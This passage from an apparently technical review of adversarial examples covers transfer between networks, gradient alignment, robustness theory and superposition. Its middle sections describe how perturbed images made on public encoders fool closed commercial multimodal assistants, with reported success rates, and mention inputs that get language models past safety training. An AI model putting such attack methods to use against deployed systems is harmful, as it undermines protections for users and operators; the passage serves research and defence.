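Robust training reduced transfer in both directions. Examples made on an ordinary wide network lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained wide network by only 1.3 points. Examples made on the PGD-trained wide network lowered the ordinary one's accuracy by 15.5 points, compared with 95 points for examples made on an ordinary wide network. Transferred examples were most effective against a PGD-trained network when they came from another PGD-trained network, and these lowered the wide one's accuracy by 23 points. Goodfellow and colleagues had found a milder form of this reduced transfer in 2014. Examples from an ordinary maxout network caused 19.6% error in one trained on FGSM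 examples, and examples made on the FGSM-trained network caused 40.9% error in the ordinary one.

Mądry and colleagues paired networks with closely related architectures because they expected transfer to be strongest between them. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared more varied networks on ImageNet: three ResNets of different depths, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. It used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. When examples were made on one network by repeated gradient steps, the other networks classified between 5% and 39% of them correctly. Examples did not clearly transfer better between networks of similar design. ResNet-50 correctly classified 17% of the examples made on VGG-16, and 18% and 21% of those made on the other two ResNets.

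These were large changes, with an RMS distortion of about 23 brightness levels, roughly 14 times the average distortion that fooled AlexNet in 2013. Changes with a distortion below 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly, as on MNIST.

Wrong labels chosen in advance almost never transferred. Liu and colleagues solved much of this problem by attacking several networks at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives the objective as

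minimise −ln(Σᵢ αᵢ·pᵢ(t)) + λ‖δ‖

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label t, αᵢ is that network's share of the total, and λ sets the penalty on the size of the change. Suppose there are four networks with equal shares. An image that completely fools one of them and none of the others still has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, so the optimiser keeps going until the others give way too. A large proportion of the resulting images carried their chosen label over to a network left out of the optimisation. Some also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier. Liu and colleagues did not know its architecture or training data, and its labels were quite different from ImageNet's.

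Adversarial examples can even transfer to networks trained for other tasks. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) developed perturbations of up to 10 brightness levels against four ImageNet networks, then tested three versions of the attack on classifiers trained on other datasets. Accuracy under attack was 18% to 35% for bird species and 25% to 37% for aircraft models, far below what such classifiers normally reach. For photographs of house numbers it stayed between 82% and 89%, so the attack can't have done much harm there.

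### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple condition for transfer from the same straight-line approximation that underlies FGSM. Let g be the input gradient of the network under attack and ĝ the input gradient of the substitute. With a Euclidean budget ε, the best step against the substitute is

δ = ε·ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂

The loss of the network under attack then rises by

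g·δ = ε·‖g‖₂·cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would follow g itself and gain ε·‖g‖₂. The transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction cos φ of the white-box gain, and this cosine is the gradient alignment of the two networks.

If the cosine is 0.2, the attacker gets a fifth of the white-box gain, or needs a perturbation five times as large for the same gain. Random noise would do much worse, because two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value.

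Under the max norm, the step follows the signs of ĝ, and the fraction becomes

Σᵢ sign(ĝᵢ)·gᵢ / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

A pixel adds to the sum if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if they don't. If they agree on pixels that hold 60% of the total gradient magnitude, the transfer attack again achieves a fifth of the white-box gain (60% minus 40%).

The size of g matters as well as the angle, because a network with a steep loss is easier to fool even when the attack's direction is only partly right. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor: how much the substitute's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, the attack may move towards a maximum of the loss that exists only in that substitute. Simpler, more strongly regularised models have smoother losses and usually make better substitutes. Demontis and colleagues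 confirmed this pattern in experiments with handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using support vector machines and random forests as well as neural networks.

Mądry and colleagues measured the angles between the gradients of two ordinary networks trained on MNIST from different random starts. The gradients were somewhat correlated at the same digit but not at different digits. When the networks were trained on FGSM examples, their gradients were much less correlated, and fewer adversarial examples transferred between them.

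On ImageNet, however, Liu and colleagues report that the gradients of different networks are orthogonal. Exact orthogonality would rule out gradient alignment as the explanation for transfer, at least for small steps, but in high dimensions even gradients that are nearly orthogonal can be aligned enough for an attack to transfer. If the attacker can make a change 14 times as large as a white-box attack needs, and both networks are equally steep and roughly linear over that distance, a cosine of 1/14 between the gradients is enough, which is an angle of 86 degrees. Liu and colleagues' single-step attack, which follows only the substitute's gradient, still cut the other networks' accuracy to between 7% and 25%. That is hard to reconcile with exact orthogonality unless curvature or the sheer size of the change caused most of the errors. Their explanation is that the networks' decision boundaries,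 which they found to be well aligned, allow the attacks to transfer.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between different networks' decision boundaries. Starting from an MNIST digit and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary at an average Euclidean distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was on average 0.32 away from the first. An attacker who goes about a fifth farther than the first boundary will therefore often cross both. When the second network had been adversarially trained with the methods of the time, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop an attack allowed to move the image by up to 5.

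They also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool a network. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the largest possible gain in loss, up to 1/α² such directions can achieve it, so a fraction of one fifth allows up to 25. For one fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 directions per digit, about 25 of which also fooled a deeper network. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 directions that fooled the first, about two of which also fooled the second.

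Models can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without those examples transferring between them. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between linear and quadratic models. They therefore think it may be possible to block transfer attacks on a model that remains vulnerable to white-box ones. Explaining transfer by aligned gradients also leaves open why separately trained networks have similar gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* lists several proposals, including that the networks rely on the same weak features of the data.

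### Transformers, speech, solid objects and text

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional or fully connected. Vision transformers instead cut an image into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. They have adversarial examples too, and the strongest recent attacks on commercial models build their perturbations mainly using transformers.

A speech recording is a list of numbers, one for each instant, so an attacker can compute its input gradient just as for an image. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech, an open speech-recognition network, transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose, using waveforms more than 99.9% similar to the originals. The attack worked on every recording they tried, but the altered recordings no longer fooled the network when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

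Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that photographs of printed adversarial images can still fool a network. Solid objects are harder to make adversarial because they may be photographed from any side. In 2017, Athalye and three colleagues optimised a turtle's surface pattern over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, then 3D-printed the turtle. An ImageNet network labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two.

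Text needs a different kind of search because a word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. A language network converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost always produces a list that matches no token. The gradient can at best suggest which replacements to try, and the attacker then has to test them. A sentence of 20 words with ten possible synonyms for each has more than 10²⁰ versions, so attackers change a few words at a time and keep the changes that work.

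In text, a change usually counts as small if it preserves the meaning, because readers can see every replaced word. Pixel norms don't measure meaning, and adding just the word "not" can reverse the correct label. Researchers have also found inputs that make language models produce outputs their safety training was meant to prevent.

### Models that take images together with text

Multimodal language models can answer questions about images. Most first pass the image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of features. Attackers can't compute gradients for closed commercial models, but several good encoders are public. In current attacks, the attacker therefore picks a target image and alters another image until public encoders produce similar features for both. The attack succeeds if the closed model then describes the altered image as showing the target's subject.

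Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested such an attack on 1,000 pairs of images with a max-norm budget of 16/255. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words. Another model, GPT-4o, scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. In August 2026 they obtained these results:

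| Commercial model | Better of two earlier attacks | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The success rates on six slightly older commercial models were between 67% and 82%, which is high for a targeted attack made without access to the models' weights. One older attack, scored the same way, succeeded only 0.1% of the time, so the scoring doesn't seem to have produced many false successes.

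A success means only that the description has roughly the right subject. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results for a stricter threshold of 0.9. At that threshold, its attack succeeded on 3.3% of images for GPT-5.2, 3.8% for GPT-5.4 and 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering were no safer overall, with rates of 3.3% for GPT-5.4 and 15.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

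The budget is also twice the customary 8/255, which makes the changes easier to see. Ordinary image processing weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. In a smaller test by Jia and colleagues on the six older models, the average success rate was 85.5% without a defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 58.7% after the most effective of six defences, a network trained to clean up images. Without the step that makes the perturbation work under changes of brightness and colour balance, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

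Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. By contrast, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the small GPT-5 models more resistant than the small GPT-4.1 models. It used a different test, in which the attacker alters both a photograph and its caption and then asks the model whether they match. Jia and colleagues report that the GPT-5.6 models resisted better than GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash.

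*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows that such images also work through the ordinary browser versions of commercial assistants. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog in one example, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in another. A third attempt worked only partly, shifting the models' descriptions of a bird towards metallic or scissor-like features. Five such examples show that the attack can work outside a laboratory, but not how often.

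### Human viewers

If adversarial examples fool unrelated networks, some of them might fool people too. Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images made to fool a group of ImageNet networks, to which they had added a first layer that imitated how the eye loses detail away from the centre of gaze. Volunteers saw each image for less than a tenth of a second, then saw a flickering pattern that cut off further processing, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

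The volunteers made more mistakes when the perturbation pushed the image towards the other class than when the experimenters added the same perturbation upside down, so the errors did not come merely from a noisier picture. The drop in accuracy was modest, and the volunteers still got most of the images right, whereas the same kind of perturbation can reduce a network's accuracy to almost nothing.

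A later study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), removed the time limit and showed people two altered copies of one photograph, for instance of a vase. One copy was perturbed to make networks classify it as a cat, and the other was perturbed towards a different class. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people picked the one perturbed towards cat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels.

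At that size, the preference was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it appeared only because the volunteers had to choose. A network may label such an image "cat" with high confidence, while the volunteers still saw a vase.

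## Other explanations: useful but fragile features, geometry, data and training

Many of the same altered images fool separately trained networks, so the accidents of one training run can't be the whole cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the cause in the data and argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Other researchers attribute adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, a shortage of data or parameters, the training procedure, or the way networks store what they have learned.

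### Features that predict the label but break easily

Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

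An animal's ears are probably a robust feature, because changing each pixel slightly doesn't remove them. A faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats could be a non-robust one. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, because using either lowers the loss.

If networks rely on non-robust features, a perturbation that makes a network answer "deer" should contain real evidence for "deer", in a form people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training new networks on such perturbations:

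1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class t.
3. Run PGD to make the network classify the image as t, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 (about two brightness levels per value).
4. Save the altered image with the label t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the saved images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version the target class was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog". To a person, nearly all the labels in the first set and all those in the second look wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs:

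| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. When the target classes are chosen at random, the visible object is unrelated to the label, so the network can learn only from the perturbations. What it learns also works on unaltered photographs, so the same patterns occur in them naturally.

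The 43.7% is lower but is stronger evidence. In that training set every cat is labelled "deer", so the visible animal predicts the label perfectly. A network that relied only on the visible animal would label the test cats "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network must have used the hidden patterns, even though it had easy visible ones to learn from.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they picked another image at random and altered it until both produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Ordinary training on this set gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% robust accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 0.25. Robust accuracy was 4.5% after ordinary training on the original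 images, and 0.8% when they built the set with an ordinary network instead. Changing the data alone can therefore make a network much more robust, though adversarial training reached 82.5% at the same limit.

The account also predicts which networks share adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained normally.

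### Objections to the wrong-label experiment

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), a set of responses with answers from Ilyas's group. One possible flaw in the experiments is that the perturbations might also shift robust features slightly towards the target class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect for the random targets, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. It can't explain the next-class result, because there the robust features lead to the wrong answer.

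*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses whether the new network merely copies the old one, a process called distillation. Ilyas's group reply that the new network cannot be copying weights, since the experiment works across different architectures. They add that if it copies features, this is what their hypothesis says, because the copied features would help on ordinary photographs only if they were useful there.

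The definition of a useful non-robust feature has a loophole, which Ilyas and colleagues credit to Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile feature unrelated to the label meets the definition, because it still predicts the label and an attacker can reverse it through the fragile part. However, a network trained on such perturbations would learn only the fragile part and would fail on ordinary photographs. The networks in the experiment did not fail, so at least some of the perturbations contained fragile features that do predict the label.

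Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that other perturbations contain nothing useful. He deliberately constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues agree that such examples exist. They claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every adversarial example uses them. A network that ignored all such features could still be vulnerable to examples like Nakkiran's.

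*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, takes the 2019 results to show that non-robust features are genuine predictive patterns, which people may miss because their eyesight or cognition is limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful these features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They tested the features with methods that don't learn from labels, including contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as related, masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models. Non-robust features were of little use under these methods, while robust and natural features remained useful. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning.

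This counts against the idea that the hidden patterns are as basic to the images as ears and tails, but it doesn't contradict the wrong-label experiment, which used networks trained with labels. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on robust features without labels were mostly not robust under AutoAttack, so filtering the data is not a dependable defence.

### Why robustness can cost accuracy

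If fragile features help a network classify ordinary images, a network that doesn't use them should make more mistakes on those images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a small mean with the same sign as y.

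If there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03·y, one alone gives the right label 51.2% of the time. The mean of all 10,000 also averages 0.03·y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its average is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The mean then averages −0.03·y, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Smaller budgets do less damage:

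| Budget | Accuracy from averaging the weak features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% |
| 0.03 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without the attack. At a budget of 0.06, no classifier can combine the strengths of both. After the attack, an input with y = 1 and a correct strong feature still has a strong feature of 1, but its weak features look exactly like those of the class −1. An unaltered input with y = −1 and a misleading strong feature looks the same. The classifier has to give both inputs the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right.

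Misleading strong features occur in 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong about at most a fifth of these, since that already uses up its 1% of errors. It is then right about at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose strong feature is correct, and these make up 95% of all attacked inputs. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if p is the probability that the strong feature is correct,

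robust accuracy ≤ (clean error) × p / (1 − p)

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 95% clean accuracy can have at most 95%. More training data can't change these limits, because they follow from the data distribution.

The proof requires p below 1 and a budget at least twice the average of a weak feature. If the strong feature is always right, a classifier can use it alone and be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. If the budget is only 0.01, averaging the weak features works well under attack.

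Robust training can raise accuracy on clean images when data is scarce. Tsipras and colleagues found this for small training sets, particularly on MNIST, where the adversarial examples acted like additional data. The advantage shrank as they added real images, and with the full training sets the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

It is less clear whether photographs are like the artificial data. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) attacked 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller perturbations generally fooled the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, the max-norm change needed to fool a network falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. But the networks also differed in architecture, and these results don't show that an accurate network has to be fragile.

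People seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, since they recognise objects accurately and small perturbations hardly affect them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. On CIFAR-10, larger networks and more training images have raised clean and robust accuracy together since 2017. At least part of the loss of accuracy that researchers measured then must have come from the networks and training sets they used.

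### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether any classifier that makes occasional mistakes must have adversarial examples. Their data consists of points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

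They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere so that the correct answer never changed, still found errors. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18. That is very close for this space, since the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

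The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from everything else is a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of 0.98, almost at the pole. In 500 dimensions it begins at a height of about 0.10, and most points are near height zero. The average distance to an error in n dimensions is therefore at most about

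Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing. With 500 dimensions this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. The bound holds for every classifier on this data. Gilmer and colleagues measured three networks at many points during training, including one with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and all came close to it.

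On these spheres, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer errors, and errors must become much rarer before the distance to the nearest one grows noticeably. The rule "inner sphere if the distance from the centre is below 1.15" makes no errors and withstands any change shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) derives a robust classifier from the distances between data points. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is at least about 1.64 from nearly all the others. Linking points that are closer than a threshold between these values connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated, and a small perturbation doesn't change the links.

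### What the geometric theorems assume

The sphere theorem assumes that the data covers the sphere evenly. Gilmer and colleagues checked whether a similar limit applies to classifiers on MNIST. They constructed an imaginary set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average Euclidean distance of 6.59 from a digit. Their ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a network with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust, so that geometry doesn't explain why real networks are so fragile.

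*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises theorems for other shapes. They show that if points are spread evenly over a sphere, a ball or a cube, and a classifier divides that space into a few sizeable regions, most points lie near a region with a different label.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the argument to classes spread unevenly over the cube of all possible images. If a region fills at least half of a cube with sides of length 1, all but 0.6% of the cube lies within a Euclidean distance of 1 of that region, however many dimensions there are. If a classifier assigns a class to less than half the cube, points with other labels fill more than half, so nearly every point in the cube is within that distance of a point with a wrong label for that class.

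However, the images of a class don't fill the cube evenly. If their density is nowhere more than U times that of an even spread, up to 0.6% × U of them can have no adversarial example within that distance. Once U exceeds about 160, the argument no longer guarantees any adversarial examples. Photographs surely occupy much less than 1/160 of the cube, since random pixel values look like static. For max-norm attacks, the guarantee is also much weaker on the cube than on the sphere.

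Human vision challenges any theorem of this kind, because a theorem about all classifiers also applies to people. People occasionally misidentify photographs, so if the sphere theorem held for photographs, most pictures would have a nearly identical copy that a person sees as something else. Experiments with unlimited viewing time have found only slight shifts in people's preferences. A defender of the theorems could answer that such copies might exist undiscovered, because nobody can compute the input gradient of a brain. A simpler answer is that photographs aren't spread out the way the theorems require.

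### How much data and how many parameters

Schmidt and colleagues proposed in 2018 that robust classifiers need more training data. In their theoretical model, as Ilyas and colleagues describe it, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of dimensions.

In an example with 10,000 pixels per image, each pixel averages either 1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other. Every pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier that uses one training image as its weights gives new images of the same class an average score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so it almost never makes a mistake.

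But most of each weight is noise. The noise cancels out when the classifier scores an ordinary image, while an attacker can change each pixel so that the noise in every weight pushes the score in the same direction. By the dot-product argument, a max-norm budget of 0.5 shifts the score by about 16,500, which is 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the classifier mislabels almost every image. If the weights are the average of ten training images, they contain less noise, so the attacker can shift the score by only about 6,500 and nearly every image keeps its label.

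Experiments in the following years agree with the prediction. Extra photographs seem to have made CIFAR-10 networks more robust, and Gilmer and colleagues removed all of one network's errors on the spheres by training it on unlimited data.

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a similar result for the number of parameters in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose that a network fits n training examples with d dimensions each, including some of the random noise in their labels. Ignoring constants, its Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change, must be at least about

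√(n·d / number of parameters)

A network can fit n labels with roughly n parameters, but it needs about n·d to fit them smoothly, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST, n·d is 60,000 × 784, or about 47 million, so a network with 470,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. The theorem assumes that the data is spread out much as in the geometric theorems. If digits vary in far fewer than 784 directions, far fewer parameters are enough.

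This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that small networks can learn MNIST from clean images but not under PGD training. However, having the minimum number of parameters only makes it possible for a network to be smooth, and ordinary training may not make it so.

### Training that passes over a robust solution

Gilmer and colleagues found that training made a robust network fragile. Their small network's decision boundary on the spheres is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly if each coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. But the label the network gives a random point depends almost entirely on the average coefficient, because the point is spread over all 500 directions. If half the coefficients are 0.3 and half are 1.3, the average is 0.8, and the network is right about practically every random point but wrong about points that lie mainly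 along a direction with a coefficient of 1.3.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on a million points, well over half of its coefficients were outside the correct range, although it made no errors on 20 million random points. When they instead started training from a network with all its coefficients correct, the average loss kept falling but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps PGD could find errors again. The cross-entropy loss falls as a network becomes more confident about typical points, and the coefficients became more extreme in the process.

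Tsipras and colleagues proved something similar for their artificial data when the weak features are slightly stronger than in the example above. A linear SVM with ordinary training reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it relies on the strong feature and reaches 95% on both. Ilyas and colleagues describe another data set on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with standard losses produces an accurate, fragile one. Adversarial training on that data set improves robustness without reducing accuracy.

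Researchers call such a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well an implicit bias. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that this bias can favour fragile networks. They studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Such training tends towards networks that separate the training examples by a large margin relative to the size of their weights. In the settings they analysed, every such network is fragile, even though robust networks can fit the same data.

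Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied networks trained on data that varies in only some directions. The training examples contain nothing in the other directions, so training leaves the hidden units' weights there at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Starting from smaller weights, or penalising large ones, reduces the problem. This explanation is close to Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, but it doesn't involve overfitting. Both proofs cover only small networks and idealised data.

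### Features stored in overlapping directions

A layer with 500 units can have at most 500 directions at right angles to one another. Networks often appear to represent many more features than that by storing them in overlapping directions, which interpretability researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from any given image, so those that are present seldom interfere with one another. An attacker can make them interfere by slightly activating many features at once.

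Suppose a network has to identify the largest of four numbers but can store only two values. It stores the first number minus the third, and the second minus the fourth. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the stored values are 0.3 and 0.2, and the network correctly outputs "first". An attacker changes each number by 0.04, to (0.46, 0.44, 0.24, 0.16). The first number is still the largest, but the stored values are now 0.22 and 0.28, and the network outputs "second". Half of the change in the gap between the stored values came from the third and fourth numbers, which don't affect whether the first number is larger than the second.

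Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained larger networks on this kind of task. They derived the best perturbation from the directions in which a network stores its classes, and found that its cosine similarity to PGD's perturbation was between 0.92 and 0.97. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which any gradient attack would roughly follow.

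Their other tests are more informative. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They also changed which inputs tended to occur together in the training data, to control how similarly two networks arranged their features. With independent inputs, the arrangements differed and 5% of attacks transferred. With paired inputs, 33% transferred. Strong correlations among all the classes forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

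Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the output. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlap between the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The two-dimensional version classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, so the effect was strongest in a network too inaccurate for practical use. Strong weight penalties produced the same effect without a narrow layer, because they squeezed the network's features into fewer dimensions.

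Gorton and Lewis tested the causal link between feature overlap and vulnerability in both directions, using small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and reconstructed them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased the overlap and made the networks easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced the overlap. The exception was networks that stored features in opposite pairs, which were less vulnerable than their amount of overlap suggested, so the arrangement of features also matters.

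Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, because nobody can measure superposition in such a network directly. They found that sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did, but FGSM examples, which are also adversarial, activated hardly any more than clean images.

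Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to cause them. Results from 2014 support the narrower claim, because FGSM fooled linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer where features could overlap.

### Which accounts fit together

Several of these explanations can all be true because they explain different things. The dot-product argument explains how small changes add up, and non-robust features or superposition would explain why the network is sensitive in those particular directions. As Ilyas and colleagues point out, a shortage of data also fits with non-robust features, because a network that has to ignore part of the information in each image needs more images. But a shortage of data can't replace non-robust features as an explanation. In the wrong-label experiment, adversarial examples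 taught a new network to recognise the target class, whereas in Schmidt's model adversarial examples made with a small budget would not.

That experiment also conflicts with boundary tilting as a general explanation. Tanay and Griffin attributed tilting to overfitting, and patterns a network learned by overfitting would not help another network classify new photographs. Tilting may still explain adversarial examples like Nakkiran's, which contain no useful features.

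*Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that the transfer of adversarial examples between networks conflicts with the intuition that gradient descent settles on quirky solutions, since separate networks should then have different quirks. The proofs about implicit bias avoid this conflict because they describe a systematic preference, which would push separately trained networks towards similar weaknesses.

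If photographs resemble the artificial data behind Tsipras's trade-off, the most robust classifiers will always be less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary ones. If the problem is too little data, as in Schmidt's account, the difference should disappear as training sets grow. On CIFAR-10 it has shrunk but not disappeared.

The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are the hardest to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis can also explain the wrong-label experiment, by supposing that each perturbation contains small amounts of many useful features. A network with enough room to store every feature separately would still be easy to fool if the fragility comes from the data, but should be robust if it comes from overlap between features. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on their artificial task, where overlap was the only possible weakness. Nobody has run the test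 on photographs, because no one knows how to control superposition in a full-sized network.

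## Diffusion image generators under attack

Researchers developed most attacks, and most explanations of why they work, on classifiers, which are networks that assign labels. A diffusion model instead creates an image from a written description, called the prompt, or edits one that a user supplies. Many researchers assumed that diffusion models are as easy to fool as classifiers. The evidence supports this much better for models that work on a compressed code of the image than for those that work directly on its pixels.

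### How a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. For each training image x, training works as follows:

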